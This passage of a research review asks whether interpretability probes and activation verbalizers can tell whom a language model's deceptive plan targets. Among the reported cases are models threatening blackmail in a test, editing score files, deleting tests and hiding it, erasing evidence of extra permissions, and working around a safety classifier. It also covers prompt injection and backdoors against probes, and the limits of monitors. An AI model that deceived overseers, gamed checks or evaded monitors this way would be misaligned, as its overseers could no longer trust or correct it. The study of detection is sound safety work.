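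There may also have been no plan. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readout, which suggests that the model recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), and in most of the others it still declined on ethical grounds. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers this experiment less reliable than the readouts. In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he points out that removing the directions may stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would change what it does next. "Threatening" and "murder" appeared in the readout even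 in the unmodified test, where the model never attempted blackmail, so these words may reflect an option that it noticed and rejected.

### The same words for different victims

The word "fake" also appears in other case studies, where the targets differ. In one, the target was Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor gave it made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the readout included "fake", "fraud", "injection" and "poison". In another, Claude Opus 4.6 was the deceiver. It had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as if it came from a human, and the readout again included "fake" and "fraud". "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. In the blackmail test, "fake" probably referred to the scenario.

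A word can sometimes hint at a role. "Injection" suggests that somebody has planted text for the model to read, which makes the model the likely target. Even such hints can be ambiguous here, because the transcript also contains a deception by the model. Opus 4.5 responded to the search results by reporting progress in interpretability that it had invented, so "fraud" could describe either the planted text or the model's own report.

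"Unsafe" also doesn't show who is at risk. It appeared when Opus 4.6 acted on the approval it had arranged for itself. It also appeared, together with "dangerous" and "WARNING", when a user told a model that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that the user doesn't seem to know about the danger. The user is at risk from their own mistake, and the model has done nothing wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm at "unsafe" would flag both transcripts in the same way.

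Sometimes it is unclear whether a word in the readout involves a person. When Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. The word might refer to manipulating whoever reads the scores, or just to manipulating the numbers.

The case that Gurnee and colleagues call "silent override" is even harder. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without reporting the change. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong value, but "hiding" had appeared earlier, when the model called the tool and before there was anything to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which described tool calls as private. It may therefore reflect an instruction rather than a decision to deceive. The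 deceived party is presumably whoever believes the value came from the tool, and since the value was correct, there may be no victim.

These are individual transcripts that the researchers selected, but an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks supports the same conclusion. Of the 40 ordinary coding prompts, half asked for code for the user's own system and half asked for code that would pass a given test. The researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared among the top ten words at the start of the response. These words were common for both kinds of prompt and almost absent in an ordinary model. If the model did write bad code, it would probably mislead the user in the first half and whoever relies on the test in the second. Counting deception words identifies the problem model with either kind of prompt,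 but the researchers did not design the count to distinguish the targets.

In a second experiment, the readout did include a word for one of the parties, but that word could easily mislead an auditor. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim from the user. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. An auditor who saw "reward" might reasonably look for a plan to deceive the reward model, and could overlook the user, from whom the model was hiding its aim.

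Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the general problem under the heading "Beyond a bag of concepts". In their example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present but not how they are related. They think it plausible that the model assigns roles to its concepts or arranges them in some richer structure that the J-lens cannot detect. Readers can work out the relation in the spider example because only one arrangement makes sense, but general knowledge helps much less with "model", "user" and "deceive".

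### A missing label does not prove a missing feature

The case against flat lists is strong, but it only shows a limit of the lists. The model may still represent the executive as the person to threaten even if the word "executive" is absent from a readout.

The J-lens covers only part of an activation. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer, and many concepts have no single token that could appear in the list. Other concepts could also crowd out a victim's name. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point. For these and other reasons, Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every sophisticated plan.

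A model can also use information that the J-lens does not pick up. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A model might similarly direct a lie at its intended victim without that person appearing in the J-space. This is only an analogy, since continuing a text in the same language is a heavily practised skill and choosing a victim may not be.

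Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also more noise and more unimportant features. He recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects many false positives. His team reproduced the central findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, so the method is not limited to Claude.

The older results on sparse autoencoders don't show whether features for particular victims exist. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. The same group had shown eight months earlier that the method worked on a one-layer model, and the open question was whether it would work on a commercial model. They studied one layer in the middle of the network and grouped the features by type of conduct. They chose that grouping to present the results, so it isn't evidence that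 the model lacked features for particular targets.

Existing dictionaries might already contain victim-specific features under labels that don't mention the victim's role. Wattenberg and Viégas expect a sparse autoencoder to find two directions for the same concept, which they call echo features, if the network marks roles with matrices. For the concept "user", one would fire when the user acts and the other when somebody acts on the user. Both could easily be labeled "user", and an auditor would take them for duplicates.

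Wattenberg and Viégas propose checking whether a single linear transformation turns many features into their apparent duplicates. If one did, that would be strong evidence that the duplicates mark positions in a structure. Researchers would then have to test whether those positions correspond to agent and patient, for instance by swapping the parties in a sentence and seeing whether the other "user" feature fires. The check would still miss any binding that depends on comparing several token positions, because a sparse autoencoder of this kind processes one position at a time.

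## Second view: the model stores who does what to whom, and a suitable probe can read it

The second view holds that the links between token positions identify the victim, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder misses these links. A model that reads "the attacker deceived the grader" can usually identify who was deceived, so it must encode the roles somewhere. On this view, the feature list omits the victim only because nobody designed it to show relations, and a probe applied in the right places could recover them.

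A model must work out who does what to whom in its attention layers. The weights can't already store this, because the attacker and the grader may be new in this text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a link that holds only in the current text has to be in the activations. The vectors that the model starts with don't contain the roles either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) notes that each word's starting vector is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog".

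Griffiths and Musolesi also measured how much role information a simple probe can extract. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and trained a linear probe to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" The F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct words, were 36 to 45%, compared with 24 to 26% when the layers were random. Retraining the whole model raised the scores to between 45 and 66%. So ordinary training puts role information into the activations, but the probe recovered only part of what a retrained model could use. The models were tiny by current standards, and the main probe could adjust the starting word vectors, which may have helped it.

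The argument from question answering has a gap, because a model might work out the roles from the text only when somebody asks. A monitor would then find no roles to read before the question. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations that the model stored before the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt did this with LLaMA-30b, an open model. The model read that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital, and then had to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives both members of a pair matching tags, which they call binding IDs. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags are vectors that the model adds to the activations:

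activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name tag 2

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2

One experiment replaced the activation at "France" with the activation from another country's name in the same place in a different text. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. Another experiment changed the position information so that the two names appeared to have traded places. This had almost no effect, so the model wasn't simply matching the first name to the first country.

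The most direct test swapped the tags. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the second tag and the first. They then added this difference to the first activation and subtracted it from the second. If the tags link each person to a city, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that was correct in the original text.

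| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both, which should cancel out | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the model had already stored the links before the question came. The tags also partly transfer between subjects. With three people, where chance is 33%, tags from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Tags from a task with longer, biographical answers gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, but they also found one question-answering task in which the model links the items differently.

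Binding IDs would resolve two simultaneous deceptions, which role marking could not. If the model deceives the user while an attacker deceives the grader, "model" and "user" share one ID, and "attacker" and "grader" share another. This needs no tensor product because each party keeps its own token position.

But a shared ID doesn't show who deceives whom. In the capitals task, the types of word make the roles clear, since people live in countries and not the reverse. The same matching IDs would fit both "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model", so a probe for the victim also needs a signal for each party's role.

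### Reading facts with propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the binding mechanism to build propositional probes, which output statements relating two concepts, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people by name, country, occupation and favourite food, so a perfect readout contained six statements, three about each person.

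The method has three parts:

1. Word-level probes examine each token and report a name, country, occupation or food, or nothing if no score passes a threshold.
2. A similarity measure estimates how strongly the activations at two tokens are linked.
3. A lookup procedure takes each country, occupation and food and assigns it to the name with the highest similarity.

The difficult part is finding the directions that carry the links, which Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace. They first shift the tags of the two people to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess who lives where and is right half the time. They then consider adding a small vector x to a name and a small vector y to an attribute. If F(x, y) is the probability of a correct answer after these changes, the useful pairs of directions are those that restore the answer only when both are present. A matrix of second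 derivatives captures this:

H = ∂²F/∂x∂y

Feng and colleagues keep the 50 strongest directions in H, out of 5,120, as the columns of a matrix U. With the strengths in a diagonal matrix S, the similarity between activations s and t is:

d(s, t) = sᵀUS²Uᵀt

They trained the probes only on template sentences. The harder tests used short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and Spanish translations of those stories. As a baseline, they asked the model about each person. In the table, "all six" is the share of texts for which a method recovered exactly the right statements. "Overlap" is the number of correct statements it recovered divided by the number of distinct statements across its list and the true list. A probe that recovers every word but swaps the two occupations gets four of the six statements right, so it would fail on "all six" and have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5.

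| Test | Asking the model: all six | Asking the model: overlap | Probes: all six | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| English stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Templates with prompt injection | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| English stories with prompt injection | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories with prompt injection | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
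| Spanish stories with a backdoor | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

The prompt injection, "Always answer the opposite," ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probes. For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The probes still recovered most of the facts, though they rarely got all six right.

These results are the best reason to probe the activations for a victim instead of asking the model, since an agent that is hiding a plan might also lie about whom the plan harms. The instruction "Always answer the opposite" affects only the model's output. But the planted note in the sales report example, which falsely claimed that the auditors had approved the doubled figure, would change what the model represents as true. A probe that accurately reads that representation would then reproduce the false claim.

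The third adversarial test measured gender bias. The texts stated the gender and occupation of two people, and the probe had to link each occupation to the right gender. Both the probe and the model's own answers did better when the pairing matched the stereotype, although the probe was significantly less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model links the facts and how it answers. A probe for the intended victim could inherit similar errors, for instance if a model tends to associate fraud with elderly customers.

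The results depend heavily on the similarity measure. When Feng and colleagues replaced their binding subspace with one that a standard method had learned from examples with two people, the overlap on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.35. Some errors also came from the word-level probes rather than from binding. On the Spanish stories, the food probe found both foods in only 58% of the texts.

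### More parties and longer texts

A real transcript can involve many more than two parties, including users, colleagues, services and other agents. When Feng and colleagues added a third person, their similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and they warn that it may be too noisy for more than two. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models track positions unreliably in long lists and use other signals to compensate.

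Their experiments copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers take the activation at the last token of the second run, just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert it into the first run. The new answer shows what kind of information the activation carried:

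| Information in the copied activation | Resulting answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical: the pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer directly to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

In a list of 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, which suggests that the positional signal was only approximate there. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. The general pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

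Gur-Arieh and colleagues then used a formula to predict the answers of one small Gemma model. The formula sums a broad bump around the indicated position and a spike for each of the other two signals. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

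A probe that identified the victim mainly by position could therefore pick out a bystander from a neighbouring sentence. This error would be most likely in the middle of a long list of parties, so the probe could still score very well in tests with two or three.

Word order matters too, because the model's attention at each word covers only that word and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about tea. When the answer came first in its group, removing the reflexive signal from the formula reduced the fit from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical signal hardly mattered. When the answer came last, the lexical signal mattered instead, and removing it reduced the fit from 0.94 to 0.75. "The model deceived the user" puts the victim last, while "the user fell for the model's lie"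 puts the victim first. A probe that used only one of these signals might find the victim in one sentence and miss it in the other.

Long gaps weaken the links further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. For the first half of the list, except the first group, almost no positional information remained, and the lexical signal also declined. The researchers wrote the filler to include nobody the model would need to track, which makes the test easier than a real transcript of that length.

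### One token can describe two parties

So far, the information about each party has been at that party's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, show that one party's tokens can also carry information about the previous party. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, an open model, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters up to that point.

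Their probe contains several classifiers, called slots, and learns which slot to use for each character at each position, so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" can have different directions. Average accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and good for the previous one. Accuracy fell quickly for earlier characters, except the first in the list. The directions for current and previous characters were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

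Bogdan and Lindsey then copied activations between prompts with different names or traits to test what the model uses each slot for. Suppose a list says that Alice is tall and Bob, who comes next, is cool. Changing the information about Alice stored at Bob's tokens changed the model's answer when the question was who came after Alice, but had virtually no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called. For the last two questions, the model relied on the copy at Alice's own tokens, even though a probe could read the trait from either place.

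This makes a successful probe weaker evidence of a plan. If a sentence about the user's losses comes just before the first mention of the grader, a victim probe might fire on "grader" because that token still carries information about the user. The auditor would then wrongly identify the grader as the victim, even though the probe read information that is really in the activation. Bogdan and Lindsey raise a similar concern about SAE features, which could be automatically labeled as describing the current party when they describe the previous one.

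The experiments did not find a fixed slot for the user or for the model. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the slots again depended on which character was current. When each described itself instead, the probe results were the same as for descriptions of anyone else. The only difference between the speakers was that characters the user described remained readable for slightly longer. All these texts were about personality traits, so a model might still represent itself differently when planning an action.

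Some sentences link one word to two people in different ways, as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" does with "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who did what in such sentences, and several much larger models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest models tested, handled the combined sentences most reliably. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how, but one of their suggestions is that these models spread the links over neighbouring tokens. If so, a probe designed around Qwen3-32B would read from the wrong place.

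*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) provides a precedent for this in a model that processes images and text. It traced a pointer that the model uses to find its answer. Along part of the pointer's route, copying the activation at any single token never changed the answer, because several tokens carried the pointer together.

### A sketch of a victim reader

These parts suggest a design for a victim reader. It is hypothetical, nobody has tested it as a complete system, and all the scores below are invented. Suppose an agent writes in its private notes: "I'll tell Omar at the bank that Dana approved the transfer from her account. She hasn't." The reader would work in four steps:

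1. **Detect the acts.** A deception probe fires at "tell", and a probe for taking property fires at "transfer".
2. **List the parties.** Word-level probes find the model ("I"), Omar, the bank and Dana. The reader also has to recognise that "her" and "she" mean Dana. Feng and colleagues found that different mentions of the same person share binding vectors, which would help.
3. **Score each party as the patient of each act.** A binding measure gives the strength of the link between the party and the act, and a role probe gives the probability that the party is the patient rather than the agent. The score is the product of the two.
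4. **Name the highest-scoring party or abstain.** If no party scores above 0.5, the reader reports that it cannot identify one.

| Party | Link to the lie | Patient of the lie | Score | Link to the transfer | Patient of the transfer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Omar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Bank | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
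| Dana | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The reader labels Omar as the deceived party and Dana as the victim. It needs both numbers in the third step because the model is linked to the lie as strongly as Omar is. It also has to score the two acts separately, or it would find Omar and miss Dana, who is losing money. Even then, Dana's bank might refund her and take the loss itself, and reading roles from these two sentences would not show that.

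The role probe is the least developed part. Feng and colleagues leave the representation of roles to future research. A simple version could use the difference between a party's average activation as agent and as patient. Dawlah and colleagues use this kind of direction, among others, to push a party towards one role or the other. The tags may also help, because they may contain some information about the act. According to Bogdan and Lindsey, Feng and Steinhardt's results show that the tag on "food" is partly different in "Alice prepares food" and "Alice consumes food".

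Errors would also accumulate across the four steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the reader would get everything right in only about 66% of cases. The English stories show the same effect. Their average overlap was 0.90, but all six statements were correct in only 55% of the texts.

### Victims the text does not name

Suppose the agent's notes say only "I'll edit the log so the tests look as if they passed." The reader finds one party, the model, which scores low as a patient, so the reader correctly abstains. But the auditor can't tell whether the plan has no victim or targets an overseer the notes don't mention. Adding "whoever checks the log" to the list of candidates wouldn't help, because the notes contain no token for that person that the reader could score. The reflexive signal in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments has the same limitation,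 because it points to a word and fails if that word isn't in the text.

A model that answers questions about such a log could probably infer that somebody will read it, so the argument that the information must be somewhere in the activations still has some force, but it doesn't narrow down where to look. The binding experiments don't show that a model uses the same tags to link an unwritten plan to its victim, because they only tested parties that the text names and facts that it states or clearly implies.

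An agent can also form a plan before it knows who the victim will be. Early in a task, it might decide to falsify a log, and learn only much later that someone called Priya reviews the logs. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the time of the decision can't contain a link to Priya's name. Until she is named, the most accurate description of the victim might be "whoever reads this", and none of these probes has a category for that. To connect her to the plan afterwards, a probe would have to score every new party against every earlier act, across the long distances at which the signals in the filler experiment faded.

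## Third view: internal features raise the alarm and a description in words names the victim

The third view uses internal features to flag transcript passages that show signs of a harmful plan, then uses a description in words to identify the victim in those passages. The features only have to show an auditor where to look, so they don't need to express who does what to whom. A sentence can express those roles, which a flat readout loses, and can describe a victim whom the text never names, such as "whoever checks this log".

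An activation verbalizer can write the description from the activations, which may contain things the model never wrote. Alternatively, a person or another language model can write it from the transcript. They can read the whole text, but they can't see anything the model didn't put into words.

A large part of the case for this division is the amount of computation that verbalizers need. The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built produce about 500 tokens of text per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. They consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A sparse autoencoder needs only a small calculation at each position, so it can cover far more text.

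### How a verbalizer learns to describe activations

These verbalizers are one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which pairs two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. Researchers take an activation, h, from the model under study.
2. The verbalizer writes a description of h.
3. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, estimates h.
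4. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the estimate is to h, and the reconstructor learns to make better estimates.

The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Always predicting the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This typically brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction misses the rest of the variance, which could include the victim's identity.

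The reward doesn't require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "user" for plans against graders and "grader" for plans against users. The reconstructor could learn the swap and reproduce every activation perfectly, but an auditor relying on the descriptions would name the wrong victim every time.

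Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the exact wording carries little hidden information. These tests would miss a consistent swap of "user" and "grader", but such a swap is unlikely because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words and a training penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from them.

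Descriptions can also score well on reconstruction without being very useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

### Why training might reward a guess

Guessing by the verbalizer is a more realistic danger than a swapped code. Suppose part of each activation represents the victim by one of four perpendicular directions of length 1, and all four victims are equally common. If the description omits the victim, the reconstructor's best estimate is the average of the four directions, which has a squared error of 0.75. Suppose instead that the verbalizer always names a victim but is right only 40% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. The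 reconstructor can learn to account for these error rates, which lowers the average squared error to 0.72 and so increases the reward, even though 60% of the descriptions name the wrong victim.

This example ignores everything else that competes for space in a description, and the evidence on whether training has this effect is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. They take this as a sign that the reward doesn't directly encourage such claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method. They curbed the increase in three families of open models with a reward that uses distributions of possible activations instead of a single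 one.

More training doesn't reliably help auditors either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge that a model hadn't expressed, recognise that a hint had misled the model, and catch a silent fabrication. All the results improved early in training, but some could get worse later. Extending the method to use several layers and positions also improved the results. The hint test is easier than identifying a victim because the misled party is always the model, so the verbalizer never has to choose between parties.

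### Asking an activation oracle

An auditor might prefer to ask who the victim is, using an activation oracle, a language model that receives activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

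The tests used models with secrets that did not appear in the text. One set of models gave users hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. When a model was secretly following an encoded instruction, the oracle identified it 59% of the time, versus 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. In another test, models learned facts about fictional people and then saw only a name. Oracles recovered the facts about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

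These results are good for such difficult tests, but they aren't accurate enough for an auditor to rely on the victim an oracle names. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when their confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. The question "Whom does this plan harm?" assumes a plan and a victim, so an oracle might answer "the user" even if the activation came from a harmless conversation.

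Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented an explanation involving memorable brand names. The researchers give more weight to unprompted descriptions, because a question supplies material for a plausible answer. If an NLA mentions a grader without being asked, that is better evidence than an oracle's answer to "Is the model deceiving a grader?"

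### Which claims to trust

The confabulation tests on NLAs can help auditors decide which claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from the descriptions and check each one. Themes were more reliable than specifics, and true claims were more likely to recur across several token positions. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

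By these standards, "deception" is more trustworthy than "deception of the grader", and a mention of the grader is more credible if it recurs in descriptions at many positions than if it appears once. But the tests covered only claims about the text, which the judge could check by reading it. Whether the same rules hold for claims about a model's intentions is unknown, because no text records whom the model meant to deceive.

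### How features flagged transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how the two kinds of tool work together. To find suitable features, Anthropic compared the model's activations on matched pairs of texts, only one of which contained a chosen concept. The concepts concerned reward hacking (getting a high score by illegitimate means), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers later added features they had noticed in individual transcripts.

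Evaluation awareness is the only one of these concepts that refers to a particular party. The others describe the model's conduct or state, so the flags were unlikely to sort transcripts by victim. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Any judgement about the victim had to be made at that stage.

The flagged episodes differ greatly in who might be harmed. A "security bypass" feature fired when the model got around the limits on its tools. In another episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired, though the solution was valid and there may have been no victim. Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

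The strength of an alarm feature is also a poor measure of intent. In one session, the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic moderately amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and refused more often. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative view of it, so a strong signal could come from a model that is about to stop.

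### Feature labels and descriptions compared

The table shows feature labels alongside the verbalizer's words for four episodes from earlier versions of the model. The first two rows show cover-ups that Anthropic did not see in the final version.

| What the model did | Feature labels | Words from the verbalizer | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and erased the evidence | Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | "cleanup to avoid detection" | None, though somebody must do the detecting |
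| Used an answer it had seen by accident and disguised this | Avoiding suspicion; strategic manipulation | "avoid looking like I knew the ground truth" | The model, as "I"; the observer is implied |
| Broke a rule of the task and added a false statement of compliance | None described | "to signal to potential checkers" | The checkers |
| Deleted a test and left this out of its report | Self-aware rule breaking | "grading will check this" | Grading, but no particular grader |

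None of the feature labels names a party. The verbalizer's descriptions are more informative, but in the first two rows they only imply the overseer. Both episodes come from coding sessions inside Anthropic, where the user presumably works for the company that also oversees the model. "Avoid detection" could therefore mean hiding from the user, a security system or a later reviewer. The user would need a warning if the model were hiding from them, while hiding from a security system or reviewer would cast doubt on Anthropic's monitoring.

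In the second row, the features, unlike the quoted phrase, show when the plan began. No worrying features were active when the model ran the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that the model found it by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active only after the answer appeared. The model then widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

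The third row has the clearest description of a target. Other phrases from the same episode mention "the grader" and suggest what it might check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise describe the false statement as a way to mislead a presumed grader. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that the model was "thinking about how to avoid detection" in what appears to be the same episode. The grader is missing again, this time because people shortened the description.

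The grader is the party to be deceived, but the victim could be someone else. The missing test in the fourth row might leave an undetected fault for anyone who later relied on the code, and none of the descriptions Anthropic quotes mentions such a person. In a test involving hidden advertising, the operator told the model to promote sponsors' products to a user without disclosing the sponsorship. The descriptions quoted for that test mention "advertising integrity" and the evaluation of an assistant, but they also omit the user, who would have been misled.

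Descriptions in words can also be ambiguous about roles. In another test, a simulated user pressed the model to help buy material for a nuclear weapon. One description referred to "escalating user manipulation", which could mean manipulation by the user or of the user. The conversation shows that the user was manipulating the model, which refused to help. A description from the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is clearer. It reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which identifies the model as the target but doesn't identify who constructed the scenario.

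### When the features and the descriptions disagree

In one session, a safety classifier, which checks the model's actions, blocked Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then planned to leave the permission out and add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the script. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text didn't mention hiding anything. An auditor with only the features might conclude that the model was deceiving someone. The verbalizer, however, described the workaround as legitimate and called leaving the step to the user "the right call".

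Anthropic considers the two readings compatible. It interprets the features as showing that the model was getting around a check, and the descriptions as showing that the model didn't think this was wrong. That is plausible, but the descriptions date from the first block, while the secrecy features fired later, as the model wrote the workaround. The model's view could have changed in between.

The description might also reflect an excuse. The verbalizer can detect excuses in at least some cases. When the model justified using the leaked answer, one description mentioned "argumentative momentum toward self-justification". The quoted descriptions of the permissions case contain no similar language, which is weak evidence that the model really considered its plan legitimate.

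The transcript helps identify the target more than either tool does. The model was trying to get past the classifier, so the overseer is the obvious candidate, even if the model meant no harm. The model probably wasn't hiding the missing permission from the user, since they could have read about it in the comment. The classifier caught the second attempt as well, and the model then wrote a clean script.

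The two tools also gave different results when the model deleted the test. Descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because so many of them mentioned a grader, and it suspects that its SAE dictionary was too small to include the feature. This is the best example in the system card of descriptions identifying a party that the features missed.

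The repetition is less convincing than it appears, though, because the system prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from making failing tests pass. A verbalizer that recovered this instruction from the activations could mention grading at many positions even if the model was not planning around being graded. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

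An auditor who verbalizes only the token where a feature fired could easily miss the target. Verbalizing one randomly chosen token has a 10% chance of finding the grader. With 20 tokens, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if mentions of the grader are independent. They probably occur in clusters, so the real chance would be lower unless the auditor happened to sample from a cluster.

### Could the verbalizer be guessing from context?

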